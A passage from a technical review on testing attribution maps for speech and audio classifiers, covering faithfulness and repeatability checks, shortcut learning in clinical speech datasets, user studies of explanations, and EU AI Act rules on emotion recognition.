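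The IoU is harder to interpret because the threshold limits how high it can be for short sounds. Dumpis and Virtanen chose the threshold that worked best on separate recordings, the 56th percentile, which marks 44% of the frames, or 4.4 seconds of a ten-second clip. Even a map that ranks every frame of a one-second event first would have an IoU of only 1/4.4, or 0.23. This limit probably explains at least part of the low IoU for short sounds such as dishes (0.20). Raising the threshold to the commonly used 80th percentile lowered the average IoU from 0.39 to 0.34.

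Dumpis and Virtanen conclude that integrated gradients comes close to two detectors built to score every time step, which had IoUs of 0.42 and 0.45. But with each detector's best threshold, their IoUs were 0.54 and 0.65, so the gap is larger than it appears in the main comparison.

IoU is also low for narrow maps, even when they mark the right place. In the tests of STAG, which compared eleven methods on four sets of recordings, raw attention had an average IoU of about 0.02, against 0.39 to 0.54 for STAG. A 40-millisecond peak inside a two-second event would also have an IoU of about 0.02. LayerCAM scored zero throughout because its maps were so flat that the threshold left nothing marked. These results show that the methods fail to outline an event, but they may still point to the right moment. AUC avoids the problem because it needs no threshold, and checking whether the peak falls inside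 the event adds information that IoU lacks.

Attribution that falls on the right sounds is also weak evidence that a model is accurate. Morais and colleagues found that five audio language models placed between 26% and 31% of their attribution on the sounds a question was about, while their accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%. The least accurate model had one of the highest shares, so it apparently drew on the right sounds and still answered wrongly.

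### When nobody knows where the evidence is

Known locations are available for words, phonemes and sound events, but these are the cases where people learn the least from a map. Few emotion recordings have marked times, and those times show where listeners heard the emotion rather than what the classifier used.

One way to test the maps is to plant a cue at a known location. The tester adds a distinctive sound at a random time to the training recordings of only one emotion, trains a classifier, and checks whether the maps highlight the sound in new recordings. Bolaños and colleagues did this with coughs.

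The test is valid only if the classifier has learned to use the cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) show how to check this in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained classifiers for five sounds on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second one, such as liquid with a woman's voice. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound. They averaged its recall for the target and its recall for all other recordings, so guessing would give 0.5.

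The result for liquid fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the woman's voice, so that classifier had come to depend on the voice. For dog sounds paired with a clock, the result stayed at about 0.79 with or without the clock, so a map that ignored the clock would have been correct. A tester who skipped this check would have counted that map as a failure.

Another advantage of planting over masking is that the tester can remove the cue without leaving a gap or an edge, by going back to the original recording. Comparing the model's predictions for the two versions shows whether the cue changed the prediction for that recording, and the tester can limit the AUC to recordings where it did. The tester should also score a loudness map in the same way, because a planted cough is often the loudest sound in the recording and the map could find it by loudness alone.

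However, a cough is easy to locate because it is short, sounds different from speech, and is enough by itself to predict the label, whereas anger may be audible throughout a sentence. A harder and more relevant test would change the voice itself, for example by raising the pitch of one randomly chosen word in every "happy" recording. The classifier may learn traces left by the pitch-shifting software instead of the pitch, but those traces would be in the same word, so the known location would still be correct.

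Planting a cue tests the attribution method on a specially trained classifier, and the original classifier may use evidence differently. To test the method on the original classifier, the tester has to return to deleting high-scoring frames, compare the effect with that of deleting random stretches, and fill the gaps in more than one way. If the original classifier is built on an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, the tester can also apply the method to a keyword detector built on the same encoder and compare the scores with known word times. A method that fails to locate words in this check is a poor choice for locating emotional cues.

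## Testing whether the scores repeat

If an attribution method gives a different map when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions, it has failed before anyone checks its faithfulness. When two models use the same evidence in a recording but the method gives them different maps, at least one map is wrong. Checking repeatability doesn't require knowing where the evidence is, which makes it useful for tasks such as emotion recognition. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map that only copied the loudness of each frame would be identical for every model.

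### Nine training runs of the same classifier

Shen and colleagues measured repeatability on classifiers built from wav2vec 2.0. For each of three tasks, they trained nine classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of new layers. Two tasks were to recognize the speaker's gender and identity in 12,040 recordings of 40 people. The third was to find the action, object and location in a spoken command.

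The study applied plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, and masking one segment at a time. Each method scored three forms of the input: the waveform, a spectrogram, and the vectors that the first layers of wav2vec 2.0 compute from the waveform. Because wav2vec 2.0 does not accept spectrograms, the study added a step that first converts them back into waveforms.

Shen and colleagues also varied the size of the segments. The masking methods first scored 10-millisecond slices of the waveform, and the gradient methods scored single input values. The researchers then summed these scores over 20-millisecond frames or averaged them over words. In a separate experiment, they masked whole words directly.

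To compare runs i and j over N recordings, they calculated

agreement = (1/N) Σ |Topᵢ ∩ Topⱼ| / |Topᵢ|

where Topᵢ is the set of the highest-scored 20% of parts in the map from run i. One second of speech has about 50 frames, so each set contains 10. If the two sets share 4 frames, the agreement is 0.4. Two random maps would share 2 frames on average, giving 0.2. They would share 4 or more about 10% of the time, so one recording is weak evidence. Shen and colleagues averaged over the test recordings and compared all 36 pairs of runs.

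| Method and segments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, finest scores | below 0.5 for most tasks |
| LIME, finest scores | barely above chance in most cases |
| Any method, fine scores averaged over words, command tasks | no higher than 0.6 |
| Whole words masked, command tasks | much higher |
| Whole words masked, gender and speaker | not consistently reliable |

Integrated gradients was generally the most repeatable method at fine resolution. Its highest median agreement between runs was about 0.7, for gender with the wav2vec vectors as input, but agreement varied widely across pairs of runs. When Shen and colleagues masked whole words, the form of the input made less difference. Among the command tasks, location had lower agreement than action and object, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location.

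They had expected averaging to smooth out small variations and raise agreement, but averaging can also dilute a brief cue. Suppose a word lasts 20 frames, the model uses a cue in two of them, and each of those two frames scores 1. If the random error in each frame's score is typically 0.5, the cue's score is twice the error. Averaging over the word reduces the error to 0.5/√20, or 0.11, but it also reduces the cue's score to 2/20, or 0.10. Masking the whole word avoids this dilution because it removes the entire cue at once.

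LIME also needs many masks at this resolution. A three-second recording contains 300 slices of 10 milliseconds, and an ordinary regression needs at least 300 different masks to determine 300 weights, even without noise. Shen and colleagues do not report how many masks they used, so some of LIME's disagreement may come from using too few.

### Do equally accurate models use the same cues?

Shen and colleagues assume that the nine models use similar cues, so they attribute the low agreement to the methods. All nine models start from the same pre-trained weights, have accuracies between 99.0% and 99.9%, and give almost identical labels (Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement).

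However, two models can give the same labels for different reasons. Men's and women's voices usually differ in both pitch and formants, so one model could rely on pitch and another on formants, and both would be right about almost every speaker. Their mistakes might reveal the difference, but a model with 99.9% accuracy makes only two or three errors on the gender test set, which has about 2,400 recordings. Among the recordings that at least one model got wrong, kappa for gender was only 0.36, but that figure depends on a handful of cases.

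Evidence from other fields shows that the assumption can fail. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many equally good models solve a task in different ways. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any two-class classifier there is another that gives the same labels but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. They also trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. On the credit-risk dataset, two networks shared on average just over one of their five most important features.

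None of those datasets contained speech, and the networks started from different random weights. The models in the speech experiment share their pre-training, so they are probably more alike, but their accuracy doesn't show how much more.

If the models do use different cues, low agreement can be the correct result. If one model recognises a speaker from the first half of a sentence and another from the second half, two perfectly faithful maps would have no top frames in common. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may identify gender and speakers from redundant cues throughout the recording, but this redundancy also means that different models could rely on different cues. The gender and speaker results therefore show that a map from one training run is a poor guide to another run, but not whether the methods or the models are responsible.

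The command tasks provide stronger evidence against the attribution methods, which probably cause much of the disagreement there. The high agreement under word masking suggests that the nine models depend largely on the same words. Yet when Shen and colleagues averaged the fine scores over each word, the highest-scored word often differed between models. The models could use different sounds within a word, but that would not explain this difference.

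### Separating an unstable method from models that differ

The simplest check is to run the method twice on the same model and recording. Any difference must come from the method. Gradients, integrated gradients with fixed steps, and one-at-a-time masking involve no random choices, so they should give practically the same map every time. LIME draws random masks, so its map can change between runs.

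The number of masks LIME needs varies between experiments. Mishra and colleagues needed about 50,000 for 10 segments. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) judged 8,192 sufficient for 20. Both studied singing detection, so a number from one setup may not suit another, even for the same task.

To test whether two models differ, a tester can give both the same few hundred randomly masked recordings and compare how much each mask lowers the target score. Repeating LIME on one model cannot show this, and the comparison needs no attribution method. If the models' attribution maps disagree, closely correlated drops mean the attribution method is probably unstable, while unrelated drops mean the models respond to different sounds and their maps should differ. The masks must be long enough to affect the output, and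 the tester should fill the masked sections in more than one way, because two models can react alike to a masking artefact.

Another approach is to train models that are certain to share a cue. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) did this in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* with classifiers that distinguish guitar from piano. In the training recordings, drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The ten classifiers trained on the simpler mixes clearly learned to use the drums. They were right 99.9% of the time on new recordings with the same pattern, but only 12.6% of the time when the drums accompanied the piano instead.

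Haunschmid and colleagues then applied audioLIME, which masks whole instruments. Where the classifiers wrongly detected a guitar, it ranked the drums first in 99% to 100% of cases, regardless of the training run or the software that separated the instruments. The method therefore gives repeatable results when the models share a cue. But choosing among four to six separated parts is much easier than choosing among hundreds of frames. With so few parts, the method could also try every combination instead of sampling them. A comparable speech test would plant a cue that every model has learned to use and measure agreement at the frame level.

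Averaging the maps of several retrained models can also make the result more repeatable. Black and colleagues found that this doubled agreement on key measures on average. But the averaged map describes the group of models, so it may be wrong about the one model a company uses.

### Small changes to the audio

Someone explaining an existing model usually cannot retrain it repeatedly, but they can change the recording slightly and check whether the attribution map stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one stability measure of this kind with any attribution.

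A common measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map over a set of small changes to the input. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version with four steps:

1. Compute the map Φ(x) and divide it by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The comparison then ignores the overall size of the scores.
2. Add random noise δ to the input, with each value drawn between −0.02 and 0.02.
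3. Compute and rescale the map for the noisy input, keeping the same target class.
4. Repeat with 10 different draws and take the largest value of

‖Φ̂(x) − Φ̂(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

where Φ̂ is the rescaled map and the double bars denote length. Suppose the scores for three segments change from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.8, 0.6, 0). The distance between the two maps is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. It would be 0 for identical maps and 1.41 for two maps with positive scores on entirely different segments.

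For audio, the noise level and the division by the length of δ need changing. In a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, noise of 0.02 is clearly audible behind quiet speech, so it is better to set the noise relative to the speech, for example at a thousandth of its power (30 decibels below it). Dividing by the length of δ makes long recordings look more stable. A ten-second recording has five times as many samples as a two-second one, so the same change in the map gives a result √5 (about 2.2) times smaller. Leaving out the division avoids this when all the recordings have the same relative noise level.

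The model's output must also stay nearly the same. The definition in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) allows only nearby inputs that leave the output unchanged. For speech, both the label and the target score should stay nearly the same. If noise lowers the probability of "angry" from 0.95 to 0.60, the label may stay the same, but the model has lost some evidence, so a faithful map may have to change.

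Besides adding noise, a tester can usefully change the signal's strength or timing. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes making waveforms of electrical disturbances 5% stronger or weaker and shifting them by four samples, then realigning the maps before comparing them. For one group of disturbance types, the 5% changes moved many of the highest-scored positions, and the intersection over union of the old and new sets was only about 0.5. Yet the maps located the disturbances just as well on average across all types. Positions with nearly equal scores can easily change places, so a tester should measure how far the peaks move as well as how many change.

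Because wav2vec 2.0 produces a vector every 20 milliseconds, shifting the speech by 10 milliseconds divides the sounds among the frames differently, and this alone can change the attribution map. Shifting by exactly 20 milliseconds keeps almost all the frames comparable.

Testing ten random changes cannot establish the worst case. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, searched for changes that would alter the maps of synthetic-music detectors. They found that changes rated as hard to hear by automated quality measures could substantially distort the maps without changing the predicted class. The finding covered three networks and two attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. A low max-sensitivity under random noise therefore does not guarantee that a map will withstand deliberate manipulation, although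 the finding does not show that ordinary background noise has such large effects.

### Randomising the model's weights

A map that ignores the model can score well on both stability and agreement between runs. Replacing the model's learned weights with random ones can reveal this, because the map should change if it reflects what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes three versions of the check: randomising all the weights at once, randomising progressively more layers, and randomising one layer while leaving the others unchanged. The tester then measures how similar each new map is to the original, for example by rank correlation.

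Some methods fail, including guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method from image research whose maps barely depend on the weights, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). The same review describes a related check in which the tester retrains the model on shuffled labels. The maps should then change, because the labels no longer have any real connection to the recordings.

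Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, combined weight randomisation with a comparison of training runs. Their classifiers, like those of Shen and colleagues, consist of a pre-trained encoder and a small classification head. They compared two trained models that differed in the starting weights of the head, then compared a trained model with a copy whose head had random weights. For each pair of models, the table shows how many of the top 25% of words or word pieces the two have in common, as a percentage of all those in either model's top 25%. Two random maps would overlap by about 14%.

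| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68 | 69 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy inputs | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the first three methods, a trained model's maps overlapped about as much with those of a model with a random head as with those of another trained model. Much of this overlap must therefore come from the text or the encoder, not from what the head learned. This is only a partial failure, because the encoder kept its trained weights and may have contained information about the task. KernelSHAP's overlap fell by more than half with the random head, so its maps depended much more on the trained head.

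This result suggests that the chance level of 0.2 in the speech experiment is too low. All nine speech models share their pre-training, and their first layers have the same weights, so some of the 0.7 agreement for gender could come from those shared parts. Comparing each trained model with a copy that has a random head would give a stricter baseline.

Haunschmid and colleagues applied the check to music, using ten untrained networks. The highest-scoring instrument varied seemingly at random, whereas for trained networks it was almost always the drums, so their method does not favour drums regardless of the model. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) presents a method for both audio and images and reports that its maps changed more as more layers were randomised, but that check used an image classifier.

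On a speech classifier, a tester can randomise the head first, then the later encoder layers, and finally the earlier ones. It helps to compare the maps from before and after with and without the signs of the scores. A random head can turn scores of (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) into (−0.5, 0.3, −0.1). The signed maps then look completely different, although each frame's score is the same size as before.

A method can give stable scores and still miss the cause of a prediction. Praher and colleagues used enough masks for LIME to give stable results, then tested it on music they had altered to change a singing detector's answer. In some excerpts, altering one of 20 segments was enough to change the answer, but LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of these cases. Another segment may sometimes have had a larger overall effect, even though the altered one changed the answer.

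### Choosing a segment size

For commands and other tasks that depend on particular words, masking whole words is the best-supported choice. Scoring 10-millisecond slices and averaging the results is not an adequate substitute. For gender and speaker identity, neither frames nor words gave consistently repeatable results. Shen and colleagues did not test emotion recognition or directly mask segments of intermediate length, such as 100 or 200 milliseconds, so anyone using those lengths needs to check whether the scores repeat.

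One way to do this is to take about 50 recordings, make small changes that barely affect the target score, and calculate the agreement between the old and new maps at several segment sizes. Chance agreement can differ between sizes. With four words, for instance, the top 20% rounds up to one word, and two random maps choose the same word a quarter of the time. The corrected value

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

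makes the sizes easier to compare. An agreement of 0.4 with a chance level of 0.2 becomes 0.25.

The smallest segment size with good corrected agreement is usually the most informative, provided the map also changes when the model's weights are randomized. A repeatable score for a word does not justify a claim about its first consonant. If only very long segments give repeatable scores, the evidence may be spread throughout the recording, and changing the pitch or loudness of the whole recording may be more informative than plotting scores over time. Applying the conclusions to a retrained model also requires comparing training runs.

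## What can go wrong when attributions are taken as explanations

Even a faithful, repeatable attribution map can mislead, because most readers infer more from it than that a particular second raised the model's score. They also draw conclusions about why that second mattered, whether the model is sound, or how it would respond to a different recording, and the attribution scores alone don't support those conclusions.

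### Knowing where the evidence is, but not what it is

Bolaños and colleagues show an importance curve for a happy utterance from IEMOCAP. The highest peak is on the word "great", with lower ones on "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". They write that the highlighted part clearly indicates happiness, and most listeners would probably agree.

It is less clear what the classifier responded to. The words all express approval, and the speaker presumably says them brightly. The classifier uses wav2vec 2.0 features, and models built on that network can respond to positive words as well as to a positive tone. The classifier could also have learned to respond to the speaker's distance from the microphone, since a speaker who leans forward on "great" sounds louder and closer.

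Varying the word and the tone of voice independently within that one second, as in the "hate" example, would separate their effects. Playing back the original performance and recording it with a different microphone would show whether the equipment mattered.

Such maps are meant only to show where the evidence is. Bolaños and colleagues distinguish explanations that find the important segments from those that identify the important properties of the sound, and they offer only the first kind. Narrowing a ten-second recording down to one second also makes it much easier to test which properties matter. But captioning the curve "the model heard joy in her voice" is a mistake, because the curve doesn't show which properties of the sound the model used.

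### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

If a map from an Alzheimer's classifier highlights the pauses in a patient's speech, the classifier may still not have learned anything medically relevant. A neurologist might well assume it had, because people with Alzheimer's disease often pause to search for words, but one widely used dataset shows that this assumption could be wrong.

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Liu and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 classifiers on different parts of recordings from the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings of the same task. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

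| Audio used | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Silence only | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence alone gave the best result. Cleaning the recordings by reducing steady background noise and evening out the volume removed most of this advantage. The remaining performance may be no better than always answering "Alzheimer's", which would be right for 63% of participants, since 168 of the 267 had probable or possible Alzheimer's disease.

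The silence result shows that a shortcut was available, but a classifier trained on full recordings might not have used it. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that classifiers do use it. They trained a classifier only on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's speech from the same sessions. It still gave the participant's correct diagnosis 83.1% of the time in the Pitt data, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin data. The much lower Mandarin figure suggests that the room or the equipment explains most of the Pitt result, although interviewers may also speak differently to someone with dementia.

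Liu and colleagues did not compute attribution maps. A faithful map of such a classifier could easily have highlighted the pauses, where no speech masks the background noise. The map would have correctly shown which parts of the audio the classifier used, but the neurologist would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Training a classifier on the silences tests for the problem directly, whatever the attribution map looks like. A careful reader might also have become suspicious of high scores in silences where nobody was hesitating, but that depends on someone looking for a problem in a map that seems to make sense.

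### An audit of five more datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar shortcuts in five other clinical speech datasets. Using three sets of acoustic features, they trained classifiers on full recordings and on the parts that speech-detection software had marked as non-speech, before and after noise reduction. The table gives the range of weighted F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 being perfect.

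| Dataset and task | Full recording | Non-speech | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

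Jouaiti and Ma write that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full audio across all the datasets, but their tables support a narrower claim. Non-speech audio did at least as well as the full recording in 8 of 15 comparisons. Three of those are from UCLASS, where the task was to identify the recording site, so background noise is legitimate evidence. The other five are all from TORGO and DAIC-WOZ. In the two Parkinson's datasets, non-speech audio never quite matched the full recording.

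Even those five comparisons are weak evidence. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them contains three. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Some classifiers trained on full recordings did no better than that, so it means little that classifiers trained on silence did about as well.

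NeuroVoz may be the most informative case. Its creators report recording all 112 speakers with the same equipment and under the same conditions. Scores on non-speech alone were still within 0.01 of scores on full recordings for two of the three feature sets. For those two, noise reduction lowered the non-speech scores by 0.17 and 0.20 but hardly changed the full-recording scores. The background seems to carry some information about the diagnosis, but a classifier with access to the speech may not need it.

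An attribution can identify a cue that the current model uses, but removing that cue doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. In the audit, Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values for a TORGO classifier that used 88 acoustic measurements, and the highest values went to loudness. Loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings, so they gave all the recordings the same average level. The score went from 0.82 to 0.83 for full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 for non-speech, because the classifier relied on other measurements instead.

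### Predicting how the output would change

A high score for a sound also doesn't guarantee that more of that sound would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

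Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to δ from its current value. It requires that the feature can vary continuously around that value and that the baseline includes values outside the range under study. The possible models must also include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this last requirement.

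Suppose the user wants to tell models whose output rises from models whose output falls. Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee anything better.

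A hypothetical example with a single feature shows why. The feature is the loudness of a recording, where 1 is the original level and 0 is silence, the baseline. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
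| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Turning the volume up slightly makes model A more confident and model B less confident, yet both have a score of 0.7. Model C responds to small changes exactly as A does but has a score of zero.

Trained networks may behave more regularly than this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

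None of those datasets contained sound, and each image feature was a single pixel. A whole segment of speech has a larger effect on the output than one pixel, so its scores may be more useful, but we can't assume this without checking.

The theorem also doesn't rule out some claims about masking, because it concerns features that can take many values, while masking treats a segment as either present or absent. Masking one segment at a time measures exactly the effect of silencing that segment, which Shapley values do not, as the example of the two shouts showed. The theorem doesn't apply to SPES and cross-attention because they are not complete, but that is no evidence that they predict changes any better.

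Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature. By their formula, n random trials within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features change together, and they estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. But someone who wants to know whether making one segment slightly louder would matter can find out in a few runs, which is less work than computing most attribution maps.

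### When a map does expose a shortcut

Attribution can reveal a real problem, as Bolaños and colleagues showed by adding coughs to IEMOCAP. They mixed one of 40 recorded coughs into each "happy" utterance at a random position and left the other emotions unchanged. They then trained a new classifier and tested it on a session it had not seen. The area under the curve (AUC) for telling "happy" recordings from the others rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

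In the published example, the attribution map is highest at the cough, and over all the recordings the maps separated cough segments from the rest with an average AUC of 0.92. A developer who knew nothing about the coughs could have played the highlighted moments and noticed what they had in common. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the explanations would "effectively expose the problem" in practice.

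That is believable for a shortcut like this one, but the classifier trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, probably because coughs were rare in its training data. A peak on a cough can therefore mean either that the model has learned a shortcut or that an unfamiliar sound has disturbed it. Bolaños and colleagues could compare the two classifiers, but a developer normally has only one. Adding coughs to sad recordings and removing them from happy ones would show how strongly that classifier links coughing with happiness.

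### Shortcuts that are everywhere, or that nobody suspects

A cough is brief and easy to recognise, but the noise in the Pitt recordings lasts from beginning to end, and maps over time handle that kind of cue badly. Suppose a recording has a hum throughout, and a classifier outputs 0.9 if any of the hum is audible and 0.1 otherwise. If the recording is divided into ten segments, masking them one at a time gives each a score of 0, because the hum remains in the other nine. Shapley values give each segment 0.08. Both maps are flat, which suggests that the evidence is spread across the recording, but a sad voice might also produce a flat map.

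An attribution map over the spectrogram helps identify some recording artifacts. A hum at a fixed pitch would appear as a horizontal line, which no voice produces, but broadband hiss, echo or a difference in recording level would not stand out in this way.

Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are also harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that demonstrably relied on planted artefacts. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, would reveal the artefact to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms, indicating that a model depended on an artefact when it did not.

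*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful reply, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. It tests this by comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This is a sensible way to evaluate an explanation method, but a developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no model known to be free of it for comparison.

The closest equivalent of a blurred background in audio is probably room echo or microphone noise. Playing the highlighted second would not help much, because a listener would attend to the voice. For shortcuts of this kind, it makes more sense to start by training a classifier on the silences, trying to predict the recording site, and testing the model on recordings from elsewhere, none of which requires an attribution map. Maps are then useful for finding brief cues that those tests miss.

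### How people use the scores

Even an accurate attribution is useful only if it helps someone judge the model better. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether attributions help in this way with 796 people recruited online. Each participant made ten comparisons between two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices. For each comparison, they saw bar charts of feature importance for both models and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in practice.

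Some participants unknowingly received placebo bar charts with random importances. Others saw SHAP values or the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple kinds of linear model. The "sparse" version of the data had eight additional features. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
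| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Participants shown meaningless placebo charts chose correctly 60% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they ignored the charts and chose the model with the lower displayed error. That model was the right answer in six of the ten sparse comparisons and five of the ten dense ones, which matches the placebo results almost exactly.

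SHAP beat the placebo by about 9 points on the sparse data and 3 on the dense data. Without the placebo for comparison, its 69.5% would look like an improvement of nearly 20 points over guessing. Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the sparse data, so real explanations can lead people away from an answer they would otherwise have got right.

The participants were not experts, and the task did not involve sound. Comparable experiments with audio maps are hard to find. The results for speech could well be worse, because "number of bedrooms" is easier to interpret than a peak at 3.2 seconds. A listener who plays that peak will hear a word, a tone of voice and some background noise, and can nearly always use one of them to explain the peak.

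An audio version of the experiment could ask people whether a classifier's answer is correct, or whether the classifier relies on background noise. Some people would see the classifier's real attribution map and others a map of loudness. Loudness is a better placebo than random scores because it rises and falls with the speech and so looks convincing.

### What EU law requires

Emotion recognition from speech is subject to specific rules under the European Union's AI Act, which defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Voice analysis seems to fit this definition, but a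 system that receives only a written transcript probably does not. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would cover many classifiers in academic studies.

The main dates, from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, are:

| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
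| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition wherever it is legal |

The last date comes from an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the requirements partly because the necessary technical standards were late.

The duty to inform people does not require an explanation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that organisations must tell people the system is operating but need not tell them its purpose. The duty also covers later analysis of stored recordings. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that giving notice does not make a prohibited use lawful.

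Article 86 is more relevant to attribution. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose requirements don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before then.

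An attribution map alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. Suppose a lender uses software that scores how nervous callers sound, then refuses someone a loan. A map might show that the fourth second of the call raised the score, but the applicant would still not know how much the score counted, what else the lender considered, or whether an employee reviewed the result. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A map could help with that if it showed, for example, that the software had reacted to a passing siren. The lender would first have to test whether the siren affected the score, because a wrong explanation could lead the applicant to contest the wrong thing.

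### Matching each claim to a test

The right test depends on the claim someone wants to make from the map.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model used this stretch of sound." | Mask it with at least two different fillings, and compare the effect with masking random stretches of the same length. |
| "This stretch had no influence." | Mask it alone and together with other stretches, in case they contain the same evidence. |
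| "The recogniser got this word from its sound." | Silence the word, keep the preceding text fixed, and measure the drop in the word's probability. |
| "The model reacted to the tone, not the words." | Combine the same words with different voices, and the same voice with different words. |
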